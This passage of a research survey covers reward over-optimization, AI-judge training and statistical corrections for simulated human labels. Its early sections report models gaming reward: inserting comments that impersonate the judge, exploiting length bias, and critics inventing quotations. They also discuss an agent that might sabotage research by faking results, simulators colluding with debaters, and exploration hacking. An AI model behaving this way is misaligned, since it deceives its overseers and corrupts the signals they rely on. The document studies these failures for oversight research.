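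The most informative recent experiment is probably the one in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), because it compares two reward models that looked equally good before they were used for training. One was built on Qwen and the other on Llama, and each agreed with two larger gold reward models about which reply was better in 79.8% of held-out pairs. The researchers then trained small Qwen and Llama models against each reward model. They tested the trained models on factual questions and on questions about nonexistent things, such as made-up studies, laws and towns.

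| Model | Invents details about nonexistent things | Leaves factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 83% | 10% |
| Llama, before training | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen, trained on the Qwen reward model | 97% | 10% |
| Llama, trained on the Qwen reward model | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen, trained on the Llama reward model | 17% | 67% |
| Llama, trained on the Llama reward model | 30% | 98% |

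The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident specifics, while the Llama reward model favored displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Their equal accuracy before training did not predict the nearly opposite behavior they produced.

By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the increase in the reward model's score had no matching increase in the gold score. In one run, this share grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The gold score leveled off instead of collapsing, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

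They also found that training did not make the models more likely to accept a wrong answer suggested by the user. The reward models failed to penalize this error but didn't reward it either. Similarly, if the simulator overlooks the flaw in the 1% of outputs and otherwise scores them like the rest, best-of-*n* selection leaves their share at 1%.

### Training on AI feedback

Over-optimization can occur without a reward model trained on comparisons. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it in RLHF, in methods that train on preferences directly, and in selection among finished outputs. It also occurs in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an LLM judge's verdicts can serve directly as the reward.

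The failure of AlpacaFarm's single-prompt GPT-4 feedback to reproduce over-optimization does not show that AI feedback is safe to optimize against. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style math problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. The reward was the average of the judge's eight verdicts on each solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

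When the model was trained against the judge alone, its accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's assessments became more superficial and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

The experiment had no human raters, so it doesn't show whether human feedback would have held up better. People can be fooled too, and Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which RLHF made models' wrong answers more convincing. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the study, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that strong optimization will expose flaws in any fixed source of reward. They still expect developers to rely on AI judges, partly because one attempt at a long task can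 run to millions of tokens, too many for people to check quickly. People would instead design the rules and audit the results.

### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues' main experiment added a debate in which the model wrote a solution, the same model criticized it in a second role, and the judge read both. If the solution earned a reward of *r*, the critique earned 1 − *r*. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, and debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers.

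The improvement in peak accuracy is modest, but the stability is valuable because, on tasks without known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

Debate moved some of the problem to the critic. Without a length limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques, exploiting the judge's bias toward length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they may have kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. With this weaker judge, letting the solver reply to the critique improved both the judge's verdicts and the solver's accuracy.

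This is encouraging evidence for debate in a field where answers are either right or wrong. The judge gave its own verdicts, and the researchers compared them with correct answers instead of people's judgments, so the study didn't test a simulated human.

### A safety case with a simulated judge

The debate safety case sketch from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, relies explicitly on a simulated human judge. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The argument has four steps:

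1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps this fraction small during deployment.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The judge matters most for the second step. In a full debate, every claim would branch into supporting claims and objections, and judges would consider every branch. To save effort, the debaters follow one path through this tree, and the simulated judge rules only on the last claim on that path. The argument then requires limits only on the systematic parts of human error and simulation error.

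To check for human error, Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates in fields such as math, where researchers can verify human verdicts. But people may make different errors in fields without known answers. Their main concern about simulation error is that the simulator might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the debaters, so they suggest testing whether it is capable of this. A simulator incapable of such deception could still be inaccurate, so a developer would also need to compare its verdicts with people's on the same debates.

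### Random and systematic error

The limits cover only systematic error because Buhl and colleagues expect random error to average out during training. Suppose judges approve of a sound argument 60% of the time and a flawed one 40% of the time. If each argument gets one verdict, the flawed one scores higher 16% of the time, so some updates reward the wrong argument. But over thousands of updates, the sound argument receives about 50% more reward.

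Suppose the simulator approves of the flawed argument 70% of the time because it is confidently written. The flawed argument then receives a higher average reward, and collecting more verdicts makes training favor it more reliably. In the DeepMind experiment, averaging eight verdicts reduced random error in the same way but didn't stop the model from exploiting the judge.

Error washes out only if it is new each time. A fixed simulator may have errors that look random across outputs but recur whenever the same output appears, and training can exploit those. Gao and colleagues analyze a simple case in which the simulator's score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise. When we select for high scores, the share of the gain that is real is

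Var(true score) / [Var(true score) + Var(noise)].

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is noise. The true score still rises in this case, so its fall in the experiments must have had another cause. The paper mainly attributes the fall to outputs unlike any the reward model had seen in training.

### Labeling during deployment

The third step of the safety case relies on online training, which continues while the agent is in use. The agent's answers and actions go through debates, and the developer regularly updates the debaters using the same reward. These updates maintain the debaters' skill, but they don't keep the simulated judge's verdicts close to human ones. To do that, the developer has to have people judge some of the current debates and use their verdicts to correct the simulator.

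Regular labeling could keep the limit valid by keeping the density ratio small. Suppose the average gap is 1 point and each round of training at most doubles the probability of any output. After four rounds without new labels, the average gap could reach 16 points. If people label new outputs after each round and the developer brings the gap back to 1 point, it never exceeds 2.

The human labels have to come from the model's current outputs. If people check 300 random outputs and find no errors that the simulator missed, we can be 95% confident that the rate of such errors is below about 1%. We would learn little about the current rate from the same check on outputs from before training.

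Errors can still cause harm between updates, so Buhl and colleagues restrict the argument to low-stakes settings. The largest possible loss from one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next update, must be small compared with everything at stake.

Experiments support relabeling, although none of them used human labels. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds in which a gold reward model labeled the latest outputs and a smaller reward model learned from those labels. Over-optimization shrank, but the improvement mostly leveled off after three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimization remained. Keeping the labels from all rounds worked best. Restarting from the original model each round was safer than continuing from the previous round's model, because models that had over-optimized were hard to repair.

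Simulators can become outdated even when nobody optimizes against them. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on math solutions from older, weaker models and tested them on solutions from newer, stronger ones. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points, and training on the newer solutions instead improved it by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

Wang and colleagues tested the cheaper alternative of checking a random sample of outputs during training. They replaced the reward model's score for each sampled output with the gold score, and penalized the trained model if the reward model had overrated the output by too much. For the same expected penalty, frequent small penalties improved the results more than rare large ones. When the researchers instead used a fixed threshold to select suspicious outputs, they found early signs that the model was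 learning to stay just below it. Random checks were equally efficient and didn't have a threshold that the model could learn.

New human labels can correct only the errors that people notice. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that optimization concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, the measured gap between simulated and human judgments could stay small while both become less accurate.

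### Can debaters push the judge off its training distribution?

In the comments on UK AISI's online version of the sketch, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, argued that debaters could push the simulated judge into unfamiliar situations. They could do this gradually or suddenly, by accident or on purpose, during training or deployment. The simulator might then stop predicting people's answers correctly. People might also answer badly themselves, because they need a lot of time to think through a kind of question they have never considered.

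Buhl, posting as Marie_DB, replied that the sketch keeps the questions in deployment similar to those in training, and that online training could cover the simulated judge too. Geoffrey Irving, another co-author, broadly agreed with the concern and hoped to find debate rules that report uncertainty when questions become too different from those that people usually get right. Irving conceded that the method won't be competitive with less cautious ones if useful questions are too unfamiliar.

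Irving's follow-up post, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, develops this reply. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but not that we know which ones. The critic may then overrule the human answer on any set of questions making up at most ε of the total. With unlimited computing power, the other debater can win only with an argument that still holds under every such set of changes.

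This protects against a few errors in unknown places, but the fraction of errors depends on which questions we count. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of the questions they normally face. If debaters make those questions 50 times as common, people will be wrong on half of the questions in debates. The post acknowledges this problem. We can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but we may not know how often each question comes up naturally, and the limit on errors is an assumption in both cases. The reply offers a plausible way to detect some of the shift, but it doesn't show that the judge would remain accurate.

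### What the argument still lacks

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is not strong with current techniques. They give no figure for either limit on systematic error, and how low the limits need to be is an open question. There is also reason to doubt earlier evidence that people can supervise more capable models. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed work that seemed to show this with simple methods and found that the human evaluators probably benefited from knowledge the models lacked. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

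Even a perfect simulated judge would not complete the argument. The debaters might avoid trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them (exploration hacking). For example, both might keep quiet about a flaw even though pointing it out would win one of them the debate. Buhl and colleagues have ideas for ruling this out but no reliable method. One commenter argued that a complete solution would be almost as hard as alignment itself.

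Debate also needs rules that stop a debater from winning with an argument whose flaw is too hard for either side to find. The rules Buhl and colleagues have in mind work only if small errors in the debaters' probability estimates don't change the final answer, and their sketch has a blank where the evidence for this should go. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which shares three authors with the sketch, adds that existing methods, including debate, have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

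Finally, the argument doesn't cover high-stakes decisions. If a single wrong action can cause a disaster, labeling it afterward comes too late.

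## Replacing human labels, and correcting with a few of them

Developers who train a model against a simulated judge have to keep collecting human labels because the items keep changing. Researchers who use simulated answers in a survey, an experiment or a test of an AI system have an easier problem because their items are usually fixed. They can use the simulated answers alone and argue that these are close enough to human ones, or they can ask people about a random subset of the items and use the differences between the human and simulated answers to correct the rest.

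Hullman and colleagues call the first approach heuristic validation and the second statistical calibration. In heuristic validation, a researcher shows that simulated and human results look alike in one setting, then relies on simulated results in a related setting without collecting human data there. The evidence might be that effects have the same direction, that readers can't tell simulated answers from human ones, or that the simulated answers fit an economic theory. None of this guarantees that simulated and human results will match in the new setting. In the largest comparison they cite, LLMs reproduced up to 81% of the main effects in 156 published studies, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant among people. Hullman and colleagues accept uncorrected simulations for exploratory work, such as planning an experiment, but not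 for confirming a hypothesis about human behavior.

### Training leakage

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, give two conditions under which simulated answers could replace human ones without correction. One is the absence of training leakage, which occurs when a model has trained on the items a researcher uses to test it and so does better on them than it would on others.

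Suppose a simulator's average error is 5 points on survey questions from its training data and 20 points on other questions. If 80% of the test questions come from the training data, the measured error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 points. If only 10% of the questions the researcher cares about come from that data, the real error is 18.5 points.

For an item in the training data, Ludwig and colleagues measure leakage by

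P(in training data | the researcher picked it) / P(in training data) − 1.

This is positive when the researcher's way of selecting items favors ones the model has seen. The selection does no harm if it is unrelated to how well the model does on each item.

One test for leakage used descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016. From the description alone, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a bill would pass the House 91.2% of the time. This is weak evidence of leakage, because only 7.4% of the bills passed, so always predicting failure would have been right 92.6% of the time. The stronger evidence is that GPT-4o completed 344 of the descriptions word for word after reading the first half. Telling it to ignore everything after the bill's date only reduced this number to 330. The same instruction increased the number of financial headlines it completed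 exactly from 60 to 73.

Better instructions are therefore not a reliable solution. Researchers can instead use a model whose weights were public before the items existed, or items that have never been public. They can also define a full set of items and test a random sample of them. The model may have memorized some items, but the memorized share should be about the same in the sample as in the full set. The measured accuracy applies only to that set, so a good score on a random sample of old survey questions is weak evidence of accuracy on next year's survey. Few researchers take any of these precautions. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing LLMs with human participants, only one of which tested the models on new scenarios.

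### Why low error is not enough

The other condition is that the simulator's errors leave the estimated quantity unchanged. Many quantities, including means and regression slopes, are the value of θ that solves an equation of the form E[*g*(*y*, *w*; θ)] = 0, where *y* is a human answer and *w* is something else we know about the item or person. If *ŷ* is the simulated answer, we need

E[*g*(*ŷ*, *w*; θ)] = E[*g*(*y*, *w*; θ)] for every θ.

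For a mean, *g* is *y* − θ, so the errors only have to average 0. For a regression of answers on *w*, the simulated slope equals the human slope plus the slope from regressing the errors on *w*, so the errors also have to be uncorrelated with *w*.

A simulator can be very accurate and still violate this. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, 60% of A and 40% of B approve of a policy, and the simulator correctly predicts the answers of 90% of the people in each group. If all its errors in group A turn approval into disapproval, and all its errors in group B do the opposite, it shows 50% approval in both groups. Overall approval is still correct, but the 20-point difference between the groups disappears. If the errors go the other way, the difference doubles to 40 points.

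Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation by Egami and colleagues (2024) in which labels that were 90% accurate produced a regression estimate with a bias of roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A bias of about 2.2 times the standard error would produce this coverage. Four times as many labels of the same kind would narrow the intervals without reducing the bias, so the intervals would contain the true value less than 1% of the time.

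Errors can also depend on the system being evaluated. Suppose an LLM judge is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Model A is right on the same 80 and on ten more, and model B is right on all 100. If we mark both models against the judge's answers, A scores 90% and B scores 80%, so the better model gets the lower score. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal always occurs when the evaluated models answer yes-or-no questions and are right wherever the judge is. They produced the reversal by using answers from GPT-4, which was 84% accurate on the multiple-choice test MMLU, to mark artificially improved versions of a Claude model.

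Without human answers, it is hard to know whether the errors matter. Ludwig and colleagues asked five OpenAI models, with nine prompts each, to label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news for a company. They then estimated how the labels related to the company's stock returns. Changing the model or the prompt changed the size of the estimated relationship and sometimes its direction. A researcher could try combinations until one gave the desired result.

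Ludwig and colleagues prove that a model is safe to use without correction for every possible analysis only if it reproduces the human measurement exactly. This standard is severe because it covers every analysis. For a single question, only the errors that affect it need to cancel out, but checking that they do requires human answers, which the researcher could also use to make a correction.

### Prediction-powered inference

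The basic correction starts from an identity. The human average equals the simulated average plus the average difference between the two:

E[*y*] = E[*ŷ*] + E[*y* − *ŷ*].

We can estimate the first term on the right cheaply from many simulated answers. The second needs human answers, but a small sample may be enough if the differences don't vary much. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds the two estimates together. With *N* items that have only simulated answers and *n* that have both kinds, the PPI estimate is

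(1/*N*) Σ *ŷⱼ* + (1/*n*) Σ (*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*).

If both groups of items are random draws from the same source, this estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the simulator is. Any bias in the first average also appears in the second with the opposite sign. The simulator's quality affects only the variance, which is

Var(*ŷ*)/*N* + Var(*y* − *ŷ*)/*n*.

Suppose 10,000 simulated answers have an average approval rate of 62%. For 200 other items, we have both a simulated answer and one human answer. People approve of 55% of these items and the simulator approves of 61%, so the simulator overestimates approval by 6 points on them. The corrected estimate is 62 − 6 = 56%.

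To find the standard error, we also need to know how often the two disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20% of the shared items:

| | Simulator approves | Simulator disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| Person approves | 96 | 14 |
| Person disapproves | 26 | 64 |

The difference *y* − *ŷ* is 1 on 14 items, −1 on 26 and 0 on the rest. Its variance is 0.20 − 0.06² = 0.196, so the variance of its mean over the 200 items is 0.196 / 200 = 0.00098. The simulated average adds 0.62 × 0.38 / 10,000 = 0.00002. The standard error is therefore √0.00100, or about 3.2 points. The 200 human answers alone would give an estimate of 55% with a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200), or about 3.5 points.

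The 10,000 simulated answers help only about as much as asking 46 more people would. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 shared items, so another million simulated answers would hardly help.

Regression slopes can be corrected the same way. The researcher regresses simulated answers on *w*, regresses the errors on *w* in the shared sample, and subtracts the second slope from the first. Ludwig and colleagues tested this on the congressional bills, whose topics trained annotators had already labeled. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills and revealed the human labels for 250 of them. The uncorrected slopes were often badly biased, while the corrected slopes were close to unbiased for every model and prompt, and their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. The corrected slopes were also more precise on average than slopes from the 250 human labels alone.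 Results were similar with as few as 125 labels.

The correction also makes it harder to get a favorable result by trying different prompts, because every prompt now gives an estimate of the same human-rated quantity. A bad prompt widens the interval but doesn't, on average, change the estimate.

### Giving the simulator less weight

Plain PPI can be worse than ignoring the simulator. If the simulator in the example flipped a fair coin for each item, it would disagree with people half the time, and the standard error would rise from 3.5 points to 5. Plain PPI breaks even at a disagreement rate of about 25%.

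A tuned version called PPI++ avoids this by giving the simulated answers a weight λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average on the *N* items − simulated average on the *n* shared items).

With λ = 1, this is plain PPI, and with λ = 0, it is the human average alone. The variance is lowest at

λ = Cov(*y*, *ŷ*) / [(1 + *n*/*N*) Var(*ŷ*)].

In the example, the covariance is 0.48 − 0.55 × 0.61 = 0.1445, and the best λ is about 0.60. The estimate becomes 55 + 0.60 × (62 − 61) = 55.6%, with a standard error of 2.8 points. The 200 human answers are now as informative as about 307 human answers alone, so tuning λ more than doubles the benefit of the simulator. Tuning helps this much because the simulator's answers are correlated with people's but vary too much to count at full weight.

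In large samples, PPI++ is at least as precise as the human answers alone. In small samples, λ is uncertain because the researcher estimates it from the same few labels. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) presents evalstats, a software package that applies PPI++ to common statistical tests and moderates the estimate of λ when labels are scarce. It reports no corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each condition in a study.

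### Choosing the items people label

The guarantee depends on choosing the shared items at random. In the earlier example of online comments, the simulator's approval rate was 20 points too high in the target, where 60% of comments were sarcastic, but only 10 points too high in the source, where 20% were. If a researcher labels a convenient sample with the source's mix of comments, the correction subtracts only 10 points. The corrected estimate for the target is then still 10 points too high, and its confidence interval doesn't account for that error.

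The selection doesn't have to give every item the same chance, as long as the researcher knows the chances. Design-based supervised learning, a related method from Egami and colleagues, uses them directly. If πᵢ is the probability of choosing item *i* for labeling, the method replaces the simulated answer on each labeled item with

*ŷᵢ* + (*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*)/πᵢ

and keeps *ŷᵢ* on all the others. The average of these values is unbiased for the human average. A researcher who expects trouble with sarcasm could label one in ten sarcastic comments and one in 50 plain ones. Each difference on a sarcastic comment would then count ten times and each difference on a plain one 50 times, which restores the right mix. Arawjo chose PPI for evalstats partly because earlier work had found the results of design-based supervised learning inconsistent.

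The labeled items must also be new to whoever sets up the simulator. If a researcher notices disagreements on the 200 shared items and rewrites the prompt to remove them, information from those items leaks into the simulator. It will then do better on those items than on the other 10,000, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo advises tuning the prompt on a separate set of items and warns that even informal adjustments count as tuning.

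Ordinary memorization is less of a problem for a corrected estimate. If the simulator has seen some of the items in training, a random subset will contain about the same share of those items, so the error measured on the subset still represents the error on the whole set.

### Why a judge rarely saves more than half the labels

Dorner and colleagues ask how much any correction of this kind could save. They consider scores that are either 0 or 1, such as whether an AI model's answer is correct, and a cheap judge that guesses those scores. They prove that no unbiased method can be more precise than PPI++ with the best weight. With unlimited judge scores, PPI++ makes each human label worth

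1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. Unless the correlation is perfect, unlimited judging can only multiply the value of the labels by a constant.

They then show that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. A version of their argument starts with a variable *y* that is 1 when the model's answer is right and 0 otherwise. If *b* is the model's accuracy, the variance of *y* is *b*(1 − *b*).

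1. Replace each of the judge's verdicts with *r*, the probability that the answer is right given that verdict. This can't lower the squared correlation with *y*.
2. The average squared error of *r* is E[*r*(1 − *r*)].
3. The average probability that *r* gives to the true score is A = E[*r*² + (1 − *r*)²] = 1 − 2E[*r*(1 − *r*)]. The squared error is therefore (1 − A)/2.
4. The squared correlation is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of *y*, so ρ² = 1 − (1 − A) / [2*b*(1 − *b*)].
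5. If the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time but no more than a share *b* of the time, then A is at most *b*. It follows that ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2*b*), which is at most one half.

If the model gets a share *b* of answers right, each label used with the judge is then worth at most 2*b* labels used without it, and so never more than two. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the limit is 1.6. A judge could reach that limit by rejecting every wrong answer and accepting three-quarters of the right ones, which means it agrees with the true labels 80% of the time.

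The key assumption is that judging is about as hard as answering. It can fail when answers are easy to check, or when a strong model judges a much weaker one. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. The proof also assumes that researchers choose items at random and want an unbiased estimate. Dividing the items into groups could help if the judge is better than the model on some groups, but Dorner and colleagues found little sign of this. When Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, the factor was above two in only six of MMLU's 57 subjects.

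In their other experiments, with models from 2024, the factor mostly stayed well below the limit. With right-or-wrong verdicts on MMLU, it exceeded two only when the best models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat.

High agreement doesn't imply large savings in human labels either. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that approves a random 90% of its answers agrees with the true scores 82% of the time. The judge's average score is also correct, but its scores have zero correlation with the true ones, so it saves no labels.

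The same algebra applies to opinions if 1 means the more popular answer. The limit of two then applies to any simulator that agrees with people no more often than always giving the majority answer would. In the PPI example, the simulator agreed with people 80% of the time and only 55% of people gave the majority answer, so the limit doesn't apply, but each human answer still counted for only as much as about 1.5 answers.

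### Even a perfect simulator may save little

The noise ceiling also limits how much the correction can reduce the number of human answers needed, because the correction compares simulated answers with individual people's answers. In the earlier example, overall approval is 40%, the variance between items is 0.04 and the variance within items is 0.20. A perfect simulator that reports the true approval probability for every item explains only the variance between items, so ρ² is 0.04/0.24, or one-sixth. Each human answer is then worth only 1.2 answers used without the correction. If the simulator instead returns one random answer per item, ρ² falls to 1/36 and each human answer is worth 1.03. Using the simulator's probabilities, or an average of many draws, is therefore much better than using a single simulated reply. A rater's profile could also help, by explaining some of the differences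 between people.

This perfect simulator would give the right answer without any human data, but the researcher can't know that it is perfect, so most of the human sample goes toward ruling out a bias that doesn't exist. Hullman and colleagues similarly warn that calibration may bring only modest gains in behavioral research because people's behavior varies so much.

### A rule of thumb from evalstats

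Arawjo turned the relationship between correlation and savings into practical advice. If *n* of *N* items have human labels, the effective number of labels is

*n*_eff = *n* / [1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*)].

With unlimited judge scores, this gives:

| Squared correlation, ρ² | Correlation, ρ | What one human label is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 1.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 2.50 |
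| 0.8 | 0.89 | 5.00 |

Real samples do slightly worse. In Arawjo's simulations, a ρ² of 0.4 made each human label worth about 1.5 labels on average and at least 1.36. At 0.2, the worst case was 1.06. Arawjo therefore recommends aiming for at least 0.4 and not using a judge below 0.2. For yes-or-no scores, these thresholds correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6 and 0.43. The simulator in the PPI example has a ρ² of 0.35, between the two thresholds.

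Arawjo also found that good agreement is a poor reason to skip the correction. On five-point ratings, uncorrected judge scores produced the most false positives when standard measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often describe as almost perfect. A consistent bias can create a false difference between two conditions, and that difference is easier to detect when the judge makes few random errors. For yes-or-no scores, higher kappa reduced the risk, but a kappa of 0.81 could still come with a false-positive rate of about 37% instead of the intended 5%.

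One of Arawjo's demonstrations, with constructed data, shows the opposite mistake, in which an LLM judge misses a real improvement. Someone adds instructions for plainer writing to a feedback tool, and the judge scores 60 outputs with and without them on a 25-point scale. The judge favors long replies, and plain writing is shorter, so its scores show no effect (a difference of −0.08, with a 95% interval from −1.15 to 0.98). Yet the judge looks trustworthy, because its agreement with human ratings is 0.83. A correction based on 15 human labels per condition, which doesn't require anyone to suspect the length bias, gives a difference of 1.43 (interval from 0.53 to 2.32), close to the true improvement of 1.5.

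### Assuming limits on the judge's errors

PPI makes no assumptions about how the judge errs. An older approach describes the judge by two error rates. Let *t* be the probability that it approves when a person would approve, and *f* the probability that it approves when a person would not. If the human approval rate is θ, the judge's approval rate is

*q* = *t*θ + *f*(1 − θ), which gives θ = (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

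In the PPI example, *t* is 96/110, or 87%, and *f* is 26/90, or 29%. With *q* at 62%, the estimate is 57%.

Dividing by *t* − *f* magnifies errors in the rates, so this correction can need more human labels than a plain human sample would. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested it with recent models in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, using benchmarks with known answers in place of human labels. Eight models judged each other's answers, giving 56 pairs. Even under ideal conditions, using the judge reduced the number of labels needed for only six pairs on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. In the best pair, GPT-5.5 judging the small Llama 3.1 8B, each label was as informative as 1.45 labels from a plain sample. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken four times as many labels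 as checking a random sample.

This comparison is harsher than one with PPI++, because the method uses labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores the direct evidence they provide about accuracy. Still, the results suggest that the problem persists with newer models. GPT-5.5 was right on about 81% of the MMLU-Pro questions, so a judge could get high agreement by accepting nearly every answer.

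Choi and colleagues had more success with a much simpler use of AI. They sorted GPT-5.5's answers into groups by its stated confidence, then checked a random sample from each group, sized in proportion to the group. With 200 human labels, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for an ordinary random sample. The confidence scores were badly calibrated for several models, but this didn't bias the estimates because the scores only determined the groups.

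Error rates are more useful if we can limit them in advance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates θ, *t* and *f* together by maximum likelihood, but restricts *t* and *f* to set ranges. By default, these are 75% credible intervals calculated from the human-labeled items. In the PPI example, they would be about 83% to 90% for *t* and 24% to 35% for *f*. These ranges and the simulated approval rate of 62% would be enough to place human approval between 49% and 64%, and the 200 human answers narrow it further.

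On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method had up to about 9% lower mean squared error than methods such as PPI++. A version that also grouped items by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were few human labels. The gains come with some bias, since each range has roughly a one-in-four chance of missing the true rate. The method also uses the same labels to set the ranges and to make the final estimate, which the paper's theory doesn't cover.

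Shen and colleagues' formulas show why firmer limits on the judge's error rates are tempting. If we knew both rates exactly, the variance would be that of the human answers alone divided by 1 + (*N*/*n*)ρ². In the PPI example, this divisor is almost 19, so 200 human answers would give the precision of about 3,700, with a standard error of 0.8 points. The limit of two doesn't apply here, because it comes from having to learn the judge's errors from the same labels.

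But if the assumed value of *f* were 5 points too high, the estimate would be nearly 4 points too low, and adding more data of both kinds in the same proportion would not reduce this bias. Errors in *f* matter even more when approval is rare. At a human approval rate of 5%, a small error in *f* causes 19 times as much bias as the same error in *t*. Researchers who borrow error rates from an earlier study, or apply them to new questions with no human answers, therefore need a good reason to believe that the judge's error rates are the same in the new setting.

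## How many people a simulator is worth

The corrections in the last section need human answers to at least some of the items under study. A pollster who wants a quick estimate for a new question has none, but may have human answers to similar questions from past surveys. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Survey Simulations*, use the past questions to decide how many simulated answers to rely on for the new one. An expanded version of the paper, revised in June 2026, interprets this number as an estimate of how many people the simulator is worth. The earlier comparison of an LLM to a call center appears in that version.

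### Narrower but no truer

In the running example, drawing more simulated answers narrows the interval around the simulator's 60% without moving it closer to the 40% found among humans. If a pollster treats *k* simulated answers as a random sample of people, and exactly 60% of those answers are approvals, the standard 95% confidence interval is 60% ± 1.96√(0.24/*k*).

| Simulated answers | 95% interval | Contains the human rate of 40%? |
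|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% to 90% | Yes |
| 20 | 39% to 81% | Yes |
| 50 | 46% to 74% | No |
| 100 | 50% to 70% | No |
| 1,000 | 57% to 63% | No |

The interval stops containing the human rate at 24 answers. With fewer answers, it is wide enough to cover the simulator's error as well as the sampling error it was designed for. If the pollster knew that gaps on this kind of question were about 20 points, stopping at around 20 answers would give an interval that reflects the real uncertainty better than one from 1,000 answers. Past questions can show how large the gaps usually are.

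### Choosing the number

Suppose there are *m* past questions with human answers, and the pollster wants an interval that misses the human average with probability at most α, such as 5%. For a question with a numerical or yes-or-no answer, the method works as follows:

1. Generate simulated answers to every past question, using the same model and prompt as for the new one.
2. For each *k*, build an interval for every past question from its first *k* simulated answers: their average ± *z* × *s* × √(*C*/*k*). Here *s* is their standard deviation, *z* is 1.96 for α = 5%, and *C* is a widening factor greater than 1.
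3. Calculate the miss rate for each *k*, which is the share of past questions whose human sample average falls outside the interval.
4. Choose the largest *k* for which the miss rate is at most α/2, both at that *k* and at every smaller one.
5. Generate that many simulated answers to the new question and report the interval they give.

The threshold is α/2 because the human averages come from samples. When the true human average is just outside an interval, the sample average can fall inside by chance, hiding the miss. This happens at most half the time, because a sample average is about equally likely to be above or below the true one. Keeping observed misses below 2.5% therefore keeps true misses below about 5%.

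The method requires every smaller value of *k* to pass too, so that a lucky result at one large *k* doesn't determine the choice. With 100 past questions and α = 5%, it allows two misses. If there are at most two misses at every *k* up to 34, three at 35, and two again at 50, the method chooses 34. With *C* = 2, if 60% of the 34 simulated answers to the new question are approvals, the interval is 37% to 83%.

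If an interval based on even one simulated answer would miss too often, the method uses 0 simulated answers and returns an interval that contains every possible value. Its guarantee therefore holds for any simulator, however inaccurate.

A more general version covers quantities other than averages, such as the shares of people giving each of five answers. For each past question, it uses the human answers to build a confidence set (a region of plausible values) with confidence level γ. The question counts as a miss unless the whole human set lies inside the simulated one. The threshold is γα.

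### What the guarantee promises

If the new question comes from the same source as the past ones, then the probability that the interval contains the true human average is at least

1 − α − (1/γ)√(1/(2*m*)).

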